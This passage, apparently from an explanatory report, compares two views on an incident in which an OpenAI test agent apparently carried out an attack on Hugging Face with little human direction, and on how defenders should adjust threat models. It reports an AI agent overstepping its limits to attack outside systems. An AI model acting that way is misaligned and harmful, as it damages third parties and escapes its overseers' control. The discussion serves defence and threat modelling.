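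Specialists disagree about how much organizations should change in response to this attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that they should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need "continuous human direction". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* puts more weight on long-standing precautions, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code and limiting what stolen credentials can do. In its view, the attacker used familiar techniques with new speed and independence.

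They are probably both right, because a threat model and a defense can change at different rates. OpenAI needed to add its own test agents to the list of possible attackers after a single incident, because that incident proved the route was possible. But one attack is weak evidence about how many people should work on that route instead of on biological weapons. OpenAI cautions that future incidents may not resemble this one.
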